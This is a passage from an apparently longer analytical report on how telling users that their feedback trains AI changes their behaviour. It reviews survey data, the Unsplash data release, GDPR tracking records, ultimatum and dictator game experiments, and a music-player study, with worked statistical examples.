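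Evidence from everyday behaviour comes from a more alarming disclosure, the June 2013 newspaper reports that the US government was monitoring internet activity on a large scale. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Marthews and Tucker, compared Google search volumes before and after the reports in the United States and its main trading partners. Independent raters had scored each search term for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government and, outside the United States, for personally sensitive terms too.

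This is the content-dependent shift from the previous section, seen in real searches. Total search traffic could have stayed level while searches on particular topics fell, and an analyst inferring interests from them would have concluded that people cared less about those topics. However, search volumes are totals, so they can't show whether the same people searched less or some moved to another search engine. Fear of the state is also a stronger motive than unease about model training, so the size of the fall doesn't indicate how large an effect a chatbot notice would have.

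Training itself seems to put people off less than one might expect. Alzughbi and colleagues created 864 descriptions of possible studies in which participants would talk with an AI about films or medical matters. The descriptions differed in seven features, including whether the data would be anonymous and how long the researchers would keep it. Each respondent judged 12 descriptions, and overall respondents were willing to join 61.4% of the time.

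One of the seven features was whether and how the conversations would be used for training. In some descriptions the data would not improve the model, in others it would make answers more accurate for everyone, and in the rest it would tailor answers to the participant. People were significantly more willing to join when the data would tailor the answers than when it would not improve the model (p = 0.03). Using the data to improve general accuracy made no significant difference to willingness, although participants considered such studies more useful and more appropriate. Anonymity had by far the largest effect.

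The advantage of training appeared mainly when researchers would keep the data indefinitely and share it widely. Participants may have seen no reason to keep their conversations forever except to improve something, but the study did not test this explanation.

These results are about people's willingness to join a study, not their behaviour in it. They suggest that training need not produce a large selection effect, at least when people can see a personal benefit. They don't settle whether there is an awareness effect, because a person may happily agree to train a model and then phrase every question more carefully, or press thumbs-up only on answers they want more of. Experiments that have people train an AI, such as those in *Opting In?* (2026), can address that question.

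### Stated concern and observed behaviour

Surveys regularly find that people worry about chatbot privacy, but the share who worry may not match the share who will change their behaviour. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. Of the respondents, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that their own would stay private. Yet 47% said they discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 35.3% said they discussed their finances.

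Concern may still affect what people share, despite this gap. A worried user may ask about a symptom but leave out their age and medication, or ask about debts only in general terms. The survey recorded the topics people discussed, not what they left out or would have asked in private. It shows only that many people raise sensitive topics despite their concern.

Tran and colleagues also tested whether people judge the use of their data differently depending on its purpose. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations, and scored each from 0 to 100 for how appropriate and how concerning it was. Compared with "improving user experience with AI", the purpose "training future AI models" lowered the appropriateness score by 0.38 points and raised the concern score by 0.54. Both differences were well within sampling error. With standard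 errors of about 1.1, an average effect of more than about three points is unlikely.

Receiving no information mattered more. Scenarios in which participants were told nothing scored 4.15 points lower on appropriateness and 2.42 points higher on concern than scenarios in which someone had asked for consent in advance. These differences are still small on a 100-point scale, and participants disliked most of the scenarios whatever the details.

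In the comparison of purposes, every scenario used the conversations for something beyond answering the user, and "improving user experience with AI" may already have suggested training to many participants. The comparison therefore shows that naming training bothers people little more than naming a vaguer purpose, but not how they would react to learning that their conversations are put to any further use at all.

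Comparing real conversations measures behaviour more directly, but the groups compared may differ in other ways. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and donate them. They compared these histories with those of 300 heavy users of WildChat, a chatbot service whose users know that their conversations will be shared. The donated conversations averaged 6.0 turns (one message and its reply), against 2.6 for WildChat.

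Karnam and colleagues suggest that people may behave differently when they know others will see their chats. That could explain part of the 3.4-turn gap between the two groups, but treating all of it as an awareness effect would be a serious error, because the groups also used different products and may have come for different reasons. The donors were willing to hand over their histories, which the most private people would presumably refuse to do. ChatGPT may also have been training on the donors' chats, so this is not a comparison of training with no training.

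The donation method may be more useful than the comparison. Participants could also donate the list of responses they had rated. Because conversation records are dated, researchers outside the company could then check, with enough donors, whether individual people rated less often after a notice appeared.

### Who withdraws, and how

The best evidence on withdrawal comes from photographers. In *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) studied Unsplash, a website where contributors upload photographs that anyone may use. In August 2020, Unsplash released data about 25,000 nature photographs for commercial use, including training AI. Contributors could opt out only by deleting their photographs or accounts.

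Unsplash had selected the photographs with a database query that stopped at 25,000 results and specified no order, so many equally suitable photographs were left out more or less by accident. This allowed the researchers to compare 8,298 contributors who had at least one photograph in the release with 3,754 whose photographs qualified but were left out.

The affected contributors' uploads dropped immediately after the release and stayed lower. They had uploaded an average of 2.9 photographs a month before it, and afterwards uploaded 1.1 fewer than expected from the comparison group's trend, a fall of about 38%. The probability that they uploaded anything in a given month fell by 6.9 percentage points, from 26.4%.

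Very few contributors left altogether. By May 2023, about 4.5% of the affected accounts had disappeared, compared with about 3.8% of the comparison accounts. Photographs by affected contributors were about two percentage points more likely to remain on the site than other photographs. A researcher who counted only deleted accounts would have found a difference of less than one percentage point and missed the collapse in uploads.

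For chatbots, the equivalent mistake would be to count opt-outs and ignore people who stay but rate or write less. But the photographers had no way to opt out, so slowing down was one of the few ways they could respond. Where a company offers an easy opt-out, opt-outs may make up more of the reaction.

The reaction also made new photographs from the affected group about 5% less varied and about 30% less novel, measured by comparing their keywords with those of older pictures. Peukert and colleagues attribute this mostly to a change in who was uploading, since professionals and successful photographers cut back more than others. A similar change in who contributes to a feedback log could be mistaken for a change in users' tastes.

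Random selection of photographs did not make the two groups of photographers alike, because someone with 50 suitable pictures was more likely to have one selected than someone with two. The affected group had been uploading about three times as much as the comparison group. The analysis therefore relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have followed parallel trends. They did so in the 18 months before the release, which supports the assumption, but if prolific contributors later slowed down for some other reason, that would look like an effect of the release. The true effect might also be larger than the estimate, because Unsplash released data on its entire collection for non-commercial research at the same time, so the comparison group received a mild version of the treatment.

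Photographers also have more at stake than most people who rate a chatbot's answer, because they have income to protect and AI trained on their work may compete with them. Contributors with several photographs in the release cut back almost twice as much as those with one. The Unsplash case shows that people can react strongly to training without leaving, but the 38% figure doesn't predict how much users would change their ratings.

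Website tracking provides a second example of withdrawal changing the remaining data. In *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry*, Aridor, Che and Salz used records from a company that tracks visitors to online travel sites. After the GDPR took effect, the company could observe about 12.5% fewer visitors. It could follow the remaining visitors for longer, and advertisers valued them more highly on average.

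Part of the explanation is that some privacy-conscious people had regularly deleted their cookies, the small files that let a website recognise a returning browser, so each of them appeared in the records as several short-lived visitors. Once they could opt out, those fragments disappeared and the remaining histories looked longer. The company could then better predict the behaviour of those who stayed, but it knew even less about those who left. Better predictions after an opt-out therefore don't show that selection is harmless.

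How large a selection effect a chatbot's opt-out causes depends first on how many people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic explain in their help pages how users can control training, but those pages do not give the share who refuse. An analyst inside a company can count them. An outsider should ask for the figure, because even without any feedback from those users it limits the possible error. If *q* is the share who refuse and everyone rates equally often, then, leaving awareness aside,

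selection effect = *q* × (like rate of those who allow training − like rate of those who refuse)

Suppose 5% of users refuse training, and those who allow it like 60% of answers. If the refusers would like none of their answers, the log's 60% is 3 points too high for users as a whole. If they would like all of them, it is 2 points too low. With 30% refusing, the figure could be anywhere from 18 points too high to 12 points too low, and the log alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

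### What to record

To interpret feedback gathered under a disclosure, an analyst should keep the following with the feedback itself:

- The exact wording of every notice, setting label and dialog box, preferably with a screenshot. This should include any text beside the rating buttons and should note which signals the text mentions.
- The dates on which each user first saw the notice and made or changed a choice. An archive such as Open Terms Archive can show when a policy changed, but not when a particular person learned of it.
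- The default setting, whether the user changed it, and what they would lose by refusing. Business accounts need a separate label, since an employer may have made the choice.
- The user's region and age group, along with the legal basis for training there, because these determine whether silence counts as permission.
- Whether the user opened the notice and how long it stayed on the screen. For a sample of users, a short question about what happens to their ratings would show how many had understood it.
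- How each conversation entered the data, whether through the general setting, a rating or a special programme, so that ratings from people who opted out remain identifiable as a group.

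## Predicting the change from experiments in which people train an AI

An experiment can show how users would have behaved, on average, if they hadn't been told that their feedback trains AI, because the researchers decide at random who is told. Even complete records of who saw which notice can't show this. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis have published a series of such experiments since 2023. According to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, the idea came from Treiman's own habit of swiping past some videos so that social media will show her fewer like them.

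The three researchers studied a bargaining game rather than videos. In the game, a change in behaviour is easy to see and costs the player money.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects the offer. Both players receive their shares if the responder accepts, and neither receives anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject offers below about 30% of the total. One prominent explanation is that low offers make people angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer.

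A responder who turns down a $2 offer loses $2, so if she does this more often once she knows that an AI is learning from her, she is giving up money to behave differently. A click or a thumbs-up costs no money, so it's harder to tell whether a change in this feedback matters to the person giving it.

### Teaching an AI to make fair offers

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recruited 217 people online for the first experiment in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* and analysed the choices of 213. Each participant played 24 rounds as the responder, with $10 to split in each. Half the offers came from a proposer labelled as an AI and half from one labelled as another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair and $4 to $6 as fair.

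The researchers told 110 participants, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a reminder: a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 also knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

The people training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01). The two groups rejected fair offers at similar rates (p = 0.58). The test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers. This gap is modest enough that many people in the training group still accepted more unfair offers than many people in the control group. Participants responded similarly to human and AI proposers.

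This content-dependent shift can mislead an AI about people who aren't training it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer wants an AI proposer to keep as much of the $10 as possible, and that unaware people accept 75% of $3 offers and 85% of $4 offers. Offering $3 earns the AI an average of 0.75 × $7 = $5.25 per round, and offering $4 earns 0.85 × $6 = $5.10, so $3 is the more profitable offer. If the people in the training data accept only 60% of $3 offers because they know about the training, offering $3 earns only $4.20, so the AI will offer $4, which is more than it needs to offer unaware people.

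Participants who rejected unfair offers gave up real money, but very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so rejecting a $3 offer could cost at most 15 cents. With four rounds at each amount, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up an average of 5 cents. The follow-up session would pay 15%, so each extra dollar the AI learned to offer there could be worth 15 cents. A participant who only wanted more money therefore had a good reason to reject low offers in the first session.

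To test that explanation, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment with about 335 people. One group trained an AI that they would face themselves, another trained one that only other participants would face, and a control group was told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69). The samples were too small to rule out a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations between the training groups, but personal gain can hardly explain most of the effect.

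This time, both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, apparently because they rejected more offers of $4. An analyst who had used the first experiment to decide which choices to correct would not have corrected the choices about $4 offers.

The size of the effect also varied between experiments. For people training an AI they would later face, the gap on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.62 in the second, although the instructions and reminders were the same. Chance could easily produce that difference. But if the same researchers get estimates this far apart using the same game, we shouldn't expect to predict the effect of a privacy notice to within a few percentage points.

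Treiman and colleagues suggest that people may have trained the AI fairly for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them. An account by TRIADS, the university data science institute that funded the work, makes this less likely. It reports very similar results from another version of the experiment, in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI afterwards. Participants who believed this could not have been hoping for a favour in return or trying to help the AI's next partner.

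A simpler explanation is that any mention of training makes people think about how the game ought to be played. Kool says something similar is possible in WashU's 2024 press release, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The experiment may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, he says, and participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". If that is so, a company can't predict how users will react to a disclosure just from what those users stand to gain by training the model.

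### A change that outlasts the training

The series grew to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Participants changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit directly.

One worry was that people behaved better because the webcam picture made them feel watched. The researchers therefore removed it from the screen, and people still gave up money to make the AI fairer, as Government Technology reports. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people who know that an AI is learning from their choices also know that it records them. Adding a group told that an AI would observe their choices but not learn from them would better separate the effect of being watched from the effect of training the AI.

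The researchers also invited participants to play again two or three days later and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained the AI in the first session played as they had before. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit, even though the first session had lasted only about five minutes.

The change may have persisted for reasons other than habit. Some participants may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent. Others may not have believed that the training had stopped, since the researchers had told them the opposite a few days earlier. The researchers could only measure persistence in people who came back, so the result also depends on the same kinds of people returning from both groups.

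Because the change in behaviour persists, researchers can't reliably measure a disclosure's effect by withdrawing it and seeing whether behaviour returns to normal. Suppose that users like 60% of a chatbot's answers before a notice appears, 50% while it is visible and still 50% after the company removes it. An analyst who compared only the last two periods would conclude that the notice had no effect, even though it had lowered the rate by 10 percentage points. Similarly, an analyst can't assume that people who switch off training in their settings will behave like people who never knew about the training.

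The participants returned to the same game within days, so it is unclear whether someone who has learned to rate one chatbot carefully would still do so a year later or on another company's product.

### When fairness costs money twice

In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so anyone who might later receive its offers had good reason to teach it by rejecting low ones. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) instead studied an AI that would receive proposals. Across three experiments, some participants were told that their choices would train the AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make in a follow-up session.

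This changed what a self-interested person should do. Suppose a participant expects to make proposals to the AI later and now receives an offer of $2. If she accepts, she gets the $2 and trains the AI to accept $2, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8. If she rejects, she gets nothing now and will later have to offer the AI more. Accepting therefore earns her more in both sessions.

The participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI.

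Anyone who applied Cen, Ilyas and Mądry's model of strategic users to people's earnings would have predicted the opposite result, because a participant who weighed present against future earnings would have accepted more low offers. The model could still fit the result if people value having a fair AI for its own sake. But an analyst who has to add that motive after seeing the data can't use the model to predict what the next group of users will do.

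It's less clear that the rejections were intuitive. Someone might reject the $2 after thinking hard and deciding that no AI should accept an insulting offer. The rejection shows that the person wasn't simply trying to earn as much as possible, but it doesn't show how long she thought or how well she understood that accepting would pay.

### Who reads the notice, and what reading does

Researchers in the earlier experiments announced the training in the instructions, so participants almost certainly knew about it, but users of real products can often consent without reading anything. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) gave participants in the game that choice to separate three possible causes of a change in the data: the kind of people who consent, simply knowing that training is happening, and reading the details.

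The first of two experiments varied whether participants could opt into training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

The 2026 paper concludes that a disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. That may well be right, but participants chose whether to read the disclosure. People who open a text about how their data will be used may be more conscientious than others, and conscientious people may reject more unfair offers even without reading it.

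An invented example shows how to tell these explanations apart. Suppose 30% of the people offered the text read it. Readers reject 70% of unfair offers and non-readers reject 55%, so the whole group rejects 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 55% = 59.5%. A second group, chosen at random, is not offered the text.

| Explanation | Readers | Non-readers | Everyone offered the text | Group never offered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
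| Reading causes the whole gap | 70% | 55% | 59.5% | 55% |
| Readers were always stricter | 70% | 55% | 59.5% | 59.5% |

Distinguishing the two rows requires comparing everyone offered the text with everyone in the other group, rather than readers with non-readers, because people were assigned to the groups at random. If the rejection rates are 59.5% and 55%, offering the text raised the rate by 4.5 points. If the offer didn't affect people who ignored it, reading the text raised the readers' rejection rate by 4.5 ÷ 0.3 = 15 points.

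Non-readers reportedly behaved similarly to unaware people, which is some evidence that reading matters. If readers had simply been stricter all along, the remaining non-readers would reject fewer unfair offers than a full group of unaware people. In the example, their rejection rate would be 4.5 points lower. But a difference that small is easy to miss. If individual rejection rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing 70 non-readers with 100 unaware people gives a standard error of nearly 5 points.

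The 2023 experiments give stronger reason than the 2026 ones to think that the information itself changes behaviour, because the researchers randomly chose who received it. They also suggest that people who don't usually read notices react too, since the training groups must have included many who would have skipped an optional text. But those participants saw a reminder in every round, so the 2023 results may better predict how people respond to a message beside a rating button, while the 2026 results may better predict how they respond to a consent screen they see once.

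In their second 2026 experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief and detailed disclosures. People spent no longer on the detailed ones, and both kinds changed behaviour by a similar amount. People probably skimmed or skipped the extra details, so the experiment can't show whether details matter when people take them in.

The resulting dataset mixes feedback from a minority of informed people, who behave differently, with feedback from everyone else. If 5% of a product's users read a notice and their like rate then falls by 15 percentage points, the overall like rate falls by only 0.75 points. That is negligible for most purposes, but not when an analyst studies a group in which many people have read the notice, such as people who have visited the privacy settings.

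### Dictator games and the people affected

In the ultimatum game, rejecting an offer punishes the proposer as well as teaching the AI. The dictator game removes the punishment, because one player (the dictator) decides how to split the money and the other cannot reject the split. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used this game in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* to test whether people choose more fairly when their choices will affect others through an algorithm.

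Participants first earned 1,200 points, worth €12, by finding number sequences in grids of zeros and ones. The researchers then paired them up, and one member of each pair, the dictator, made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. One option, which the researchers called selfish, always gave the dictator at least as much as the other. A random forest, a standard machine learning method that combines many decision trees, learned from these choices and predicted what the dictator would choose in a 31st round. The pair received points according to that prediction.

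Everyone, including the baseline group, knew about the training, so the experiment can't measure the effect of learning about it. The researchers varied how widely the algorithm's decisions would apply and whom they might harm.

Telling dictators that their choices would also train the algorithm for a future pair of participants made no difference. Neither did paying them later according to how well that pair did, as long as dictators stayed in the stronger position. Behaviour changed when the researchers combined that payment with a 50% chance that the dictator and the receiver would swap payoffs. Dictators then chose equal splits significantly more often and were more willing to give up their own points when this raised the total for the pair. According to Klockmann and colleagues, the change was too large to be explained by dictators maximising their expected earnings. One interpretation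 they offer is that dictators took a broader view because they were uncertain about their own position.

This is consistent with the ultimatum game, in which people gave up money for strangers without any risk to themselves, because the two sets of experiments made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew about training with people who didn't, whereas everyone who played the dictator role knew. Among people who knew, it made little difference in either game whether the AI would affect them or somebody else. A notice explaining that feedback "helps improve the model for everyone" may therefore add little to one that merely mentions training.

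The cost of being fair also differed between the two games. Rejecting a bad offer in the ultimatum game cost a few cents and punished someone who had behaved badly. A generous player in the dictator game gave points to a stranger who had done nothing to earn them in that round. People may be more willing to teach an AI fairness when doing so is cheap and satisfying than when it only costs them money.

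### How much one person counts

The participants in all these games had reason to think their own choices would affect the AI. A person who rates a popular chatbot knows, or could guess, that her rating is one among millions. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested what happens when each person has less influence. It used the same kind of dictator game, and the algorithm's decision in the 31st round accounted for half of the total payoff.

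| Treatment | Choices that trained the algorithm | Whose payoffs it decided | Dictators' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | The dictator's own | The dictator's pair | Less selfish |
| Full Pivotality-Others | The dictator's own | A different pair | Less selfish |
| Shared Pivotality | The dictator's and one other's | Both dictators' pairs | More selfish |
| No Pivotality | The dictator's and 99 others' | The dictator's pair | More selfish |

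Klockmann and colleagues attribute the selfishness in the last treatment to a weaker sense of responsibility. A dictator who trains the algorithm with 99 others can tell herself that the outcome isn't really up to her. She also has a financial reason to take more now, because her present choices barely affect her future payoff. But the second treatment suggests that this financial reason doesn't explain the selfishness. There, a dictator's choices had no effect on her own future payoff, although she alone determined what the algorithm would do to another pair. These dictators chose much as those in the first treatment did.

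People made more selfish choices when they shared the training with just one other person. This matters for large products because it suggests that even a few other trainers can make people feel less responsible. It also makes it harder to extrapolate from Treiman and colleagues' results, because they told participants about an AI trained on their responses without stressing that other people's choices would be used too. An experiment that varied both whether people were told about the training and how many people trained the AI would show how much of the disclosure effect remains in a large group.

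Until then, the dictator results give a reason to expect less altruistic teaching on a shared chatbot than in the ultimatum game, but no reason to expect users to protect their privacy less. A person who asks about a rash may care little that her rating barely affects the model, but the company still stores her conversation, however many others it has. Having many users weakens the wish to improve the model more than the wish to keep something out of it. Informed users of a popular chatbot would therefore probably withhold feedback on sensitive subjects more often than they reward answers for the public good.

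### Carrying the results over to products

The small stakes in these experiments are realistic for many kinds of deployment feedback. Pressing thumbs-down to teach a chatbot a lesson is an even smaller sacrifice than giving up 15 cents, and skipping an enjoyable song means missing a few minutes of pleasure. The experiments may be a worse guide to actions that require a larger sacrifice, such as buying a product or giving up a useful conversation, since few people would be as principled with $1,000 as with 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted unfair offers more often when more money was at stake.

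People in the games had almost nothing to lose from training the AI, because nobody's job depended on what it learned about splitting $10. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports a large survey experiment with full-time workers in the United States. When workers were made aware that data from workplace surveillance could train AI to replicate their expertise, they held back knowledge to protect their careers. Peukert and colleagues similarly found that photographers on Unsplash uploaded less after their pictures became training data. Knowing that they are training an AI makes people teach it in a game, but can make them withhold knowledge when it might replace them. A programmer rating a coding assistant may want both to teach it and to hold back.

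Even the direction of the change depends on what people want the AI to learn. The ultimatum game has a widely shared norm, so most people who wanted to improve the AI trained it in the same direction. Few products have such a norm. Treiman and colleagues mention the allocation of donated kidneys, where people disagree about how much weight to give waiting time, age and urgency. Some users who learn that their ratings train a chatbot may reward short answers to discourage rambling, while others reward long ones to encourage detail. The average rating could then stay the same even though both groups rated differently than before.

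Some people also teach an AI to misbehave. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it racist, sexist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. The people who taught Tay most actively were hardly typical users, and the incident can't show how common such behaviour is. But it shows that publicly announcing that an AI is learning can attract people who would otherwise have given no feedback. An experiment with a fixed group of paid participants would not detect this effect.

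Participants in the 2023 experiments also had to guess what their choices were training the AI to do, which might have been to make fair offers or to get as much money as possible for itself. Treiman and colleagues expect people to adapt to whatever goal the researchers state, and to become more punitive if that goal is the AI's own gain. The effect of a product's notice could likewise depend on the goal it gives. "We use ratings to make answers more accurate" encourages users to judge accuracy, while "we use ratings to keep you engaged" might encourage them to rate defensively.

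The games help predict which conditions make a change more likely, but they are much less useful for predicting its size. A change is more likely when users see a reminder at the moment they act, when they lose little by acting differently, and when they have a clear idea of what the AI ought to learn. A consent screen that most people click through perhaps meets the second condition but not the others, so the 0.36 or 0.62 standard deviations from the ultimatum game would be a poor forecast of its effect. Cen and colleagues' experiment with a music player is closer to an ordinary product, because people reacted to songs.

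### Distortion or considered preference

Whether the trained behaviour is an error depends partly on the chosen target. If an analyst wants to know what people accept when nothing is learning from them, the extra rejections are a distortion. But they are arguably a better guide to what people want, because participants gave up money to make them, however little, and did so even when only strangers would face the AI. Someone who behaves more fairly when setting an example may be showing how she would like others to behave.

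The swap in the dictator game strengthens this case. Klockmann and colleagues modelled it on the philosopher John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will hold in it. Anyone who accepts Rawls's reasoning would trust dictators' choices more when the dictators might end up as the receiver than when their position was secure. An algorithm trained on the choices of secure dictators would have learned the more selfish standard.

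Other results suggest that people did not carefully consider the change. They rejected unfair offers even when nobody would meet the AI, and when doing so would lower their own later earnings. They kept rejecting them after the training had ended, but a habit picked up in five minutes is unlikely to be a settled conviction. According to WashU, the researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments about their motives, so we don't know how many meant to teach the AI something.

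The dilution experiment raises a harder problem, because it's unclear which behaviour to call undistorted. The dictators became more selfish when they shared responsibility with one other person, although nothing suggests that they cared less about fairness in general. An analyst would infer different social preferences from the choices people made as the only trainer than from those they made as one trainer among a hundred. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that developers should build explicit ethical guidelines into such systems instead of just adding up people's choices. That would avoid relying on diluted choices, but somebody would still have to decide what the guidelines say.

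Even a considered preference can be the wrong thing for an AI to learn. Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because they know their driving trains a self-driving car. They may sincerely believe that everyone should stop at a yellow light. But drivers in St. Louis often run short yellow lights, and a car that had learned only from careful trainers might be more dangerous there because it wouldn't drive like the people around it. The car's developer needs to know how the trainers think people should drive, to decide how the car should behave, and also how they drive when they aren't being careful for the AI's sake, to predict what other drivers will do. Data recorded only while people know they are training the car can't provide both.

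Researchers could test how well the changed choices reflect participants' considered views. After a delay, they could show each participant two unlabeled sets of her own choices, one made while training the AI and one made when she knew nothing about the training, and ask which set an AI should learn from. The order in which participants made the two sets would have to vary, and those who trained first would need a long gap before the second set, since the habit they formed while training can last for days. If most people picked the choices they made while training, an analyst seeking their reflective preferences would have a reason to keep the altered feedback.

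## Predicting how likes, skips and listening time change

The bargaining games showed that people act differently when an AI learns from them. An analyst at a music or video service also needs to know which signals will change, and in which direction. Cen and colleagues tested this with a music player they built. Participants could like, dislike, skip or restart each song and jump to any point in it, much as they could on Spotify.

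### Naive and strategic listeners

The experiment rests on the model of naive and strategic users introduced earlier. At each step *t*, the service recommends an item *Z*ₜ and the user responds with a behaviour *B*ₜ, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". The response brings an immediate payoff, *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ). A naive user considers only this payoff:

*B*ₜ = the behaviour *B* that maximises *U*(*B*, *Z*ₜ)

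A strategic user chooses a policy *π*, which is a rule for responding to any item she might get, so as to maximise her expected total payoff over all *T* steps:

*π* = the policy that maximises E[Σ *U*(*B*ₜ, *Z*ₜ)], summed from *t* = 1 to *T*

Here E is the average she expects, given what she believes about how the algorithm turns her behaviour into later recommendations. When *T* is 1, she has no later recommendations to influence, and the two formulas give the same behaviour.

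The naive formula doesn't include the user's beliefs about the algorithm or the number of steps to come. Cen and colleagues therefore reasoned that if changing either one changed people's behaviour, those people were not naive.

The model describes listening time better than it describes likes. A listener who leaves a good song early loses some enjoyment, but she loses almost nothing by pressing a button, and Cen and colleagues note that she may enjoy a song equally whether she presses "like" or "dislike". The naive formula then doesn't determine which button she presses, or whether she presses one at all. To treat likes as a naive user's opinions, an analyst must also assume that people rate honestly when they have nothing to gain from their ratings.

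### Same songs, different instructions

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, leaving 657. Before any music played, a random half of the participants read that the study would use their behaviour to learn what music the general population likes. The other half read that the researchers were testing an algorithm for discovering music, which would learn their own preferences and recommend songs for them to judge at the end.

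Everyone then spent five minutes in a warm-up session, with instructions to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify or Pandora. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers randomly gave each person one of three messages. The control message repeated the warm-up instruction. Another message told people that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, and the third told them it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. Combining the two descriptions of the study with the three messages produced six groups.

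The player chose songs at random from a bank of hits in 16 genres, regardless of what participants did. On a real service, someone who likes several punk songs soon hears more punk, so a later change in her behaviour may come from the new songs. In the experiment, only the instructions differed systematically between groups.

The researchers could use the warm-up as a baseline for judging the messages, because nobody had seen a message yet. But participants had already read the promise of recommendations, which may have changed their behavior during the warm-up, so it could not serve as a baseline for that promise.

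### What the instructions changed

The table compares each message with the control message, and the promise of recommendations with the description that made no such promise.

| Behaviour in the second session | Message about likes | Message about listening time | Promise of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips in a song's first five seconds | No clear change | No clear change | +3.0 |
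| Other clicks, such as pausing or jumping ahead | No clear change | No clear change | +6.9 |
| Average listening time per song | No clear change | No clear change | About a fifth shorter |
| Variation in listening time between songs | About a sixth less (p = 0.06) | About a sixth more (p = 0.06) | About a quarter less |

A small change in wording nearly doubled the number of likes and dislikes. People who read that likes matter gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time matters. The message about listening time reduced likes relative to the control message, even though it didn't mention them. Participants who saw the control message had apparently assumed, from their experience of other services, that likes counted.

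The messages also changed who gave ratings. Among participants who read the control message, 15% rated at most one song, compared with 4% of those told that likes matter and 23% of those told that listening time matters. Telling users which signal matters can therefore bring in people who would otherwise have left no rating, and their tastes may differ from those of the usual raters. The promise of recommendations mostly made active people more active. About 15% rated at most one song with or without it, but it raised the share who gave more than 20 ratings from 6% to 17%.

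Listening time shows how the exogeneity assumption can fail. A service that treats a short listen as dislike would conclude that people expecting recommendations enjoyed the music less, although their songs came from the same pool as everyone else's. Cen and colleagues think these people were going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from.

Faster listening could also account for many of the extra ratings. For example, a hypothetical listener who spends 30 seconds on each song hears 10 songs in five minutes and rates six of them. If she spends only 20 seconds on each, she hears 15 songs in the same time and rates nine, even though she is no more likely to rate any given song.

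Cen and colleagues found that both messages clearly changed the share of songs that people rated, but the promise of recommendations had no clear effect. It raised the log-odds of rating a song by an estimated 0.17, with an equally large standard error. An analyst who sees more ratings after a disclosure should therefore count ratings per item as well as per session.

The results for variation in listening time are weaker. A strategic listener might exaggerate her tastes by playing songs she wants more of for longer and leaving the rest sooner, which would increase the variation. Variation was higher with the message about listening time and lower with the message about likes, but neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests. The promise of recommendations clearly reduced the variation, but this may partly be because listening times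 were shorter, and shorter times can vary less.

The researchers had planned to study people under 25 separately, but they had only 72 of them, so they divided participants at age 35 instead. The promise of recommendations led younger participants to make 5.6 more quick skips and older ones to make 1.3 more (p = 0.03). Ratings and other clicks increased more among older participants, but those age differences could be due to chance.

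People who used music services more than once a week gave 4.7 more ratings when they expected recommendations, while less frequent users gave 1.5 more (p = 0.03). This fits the strategic formula, since frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations. But Cen and colleagues compared several behaviours across several groups, and that many comparisons can be expected to produce a few low p-values by chance. The subgroup figures are better used as hypotheses to test on a service's own users than as corrections to its data.

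### Strategy or helpfulness

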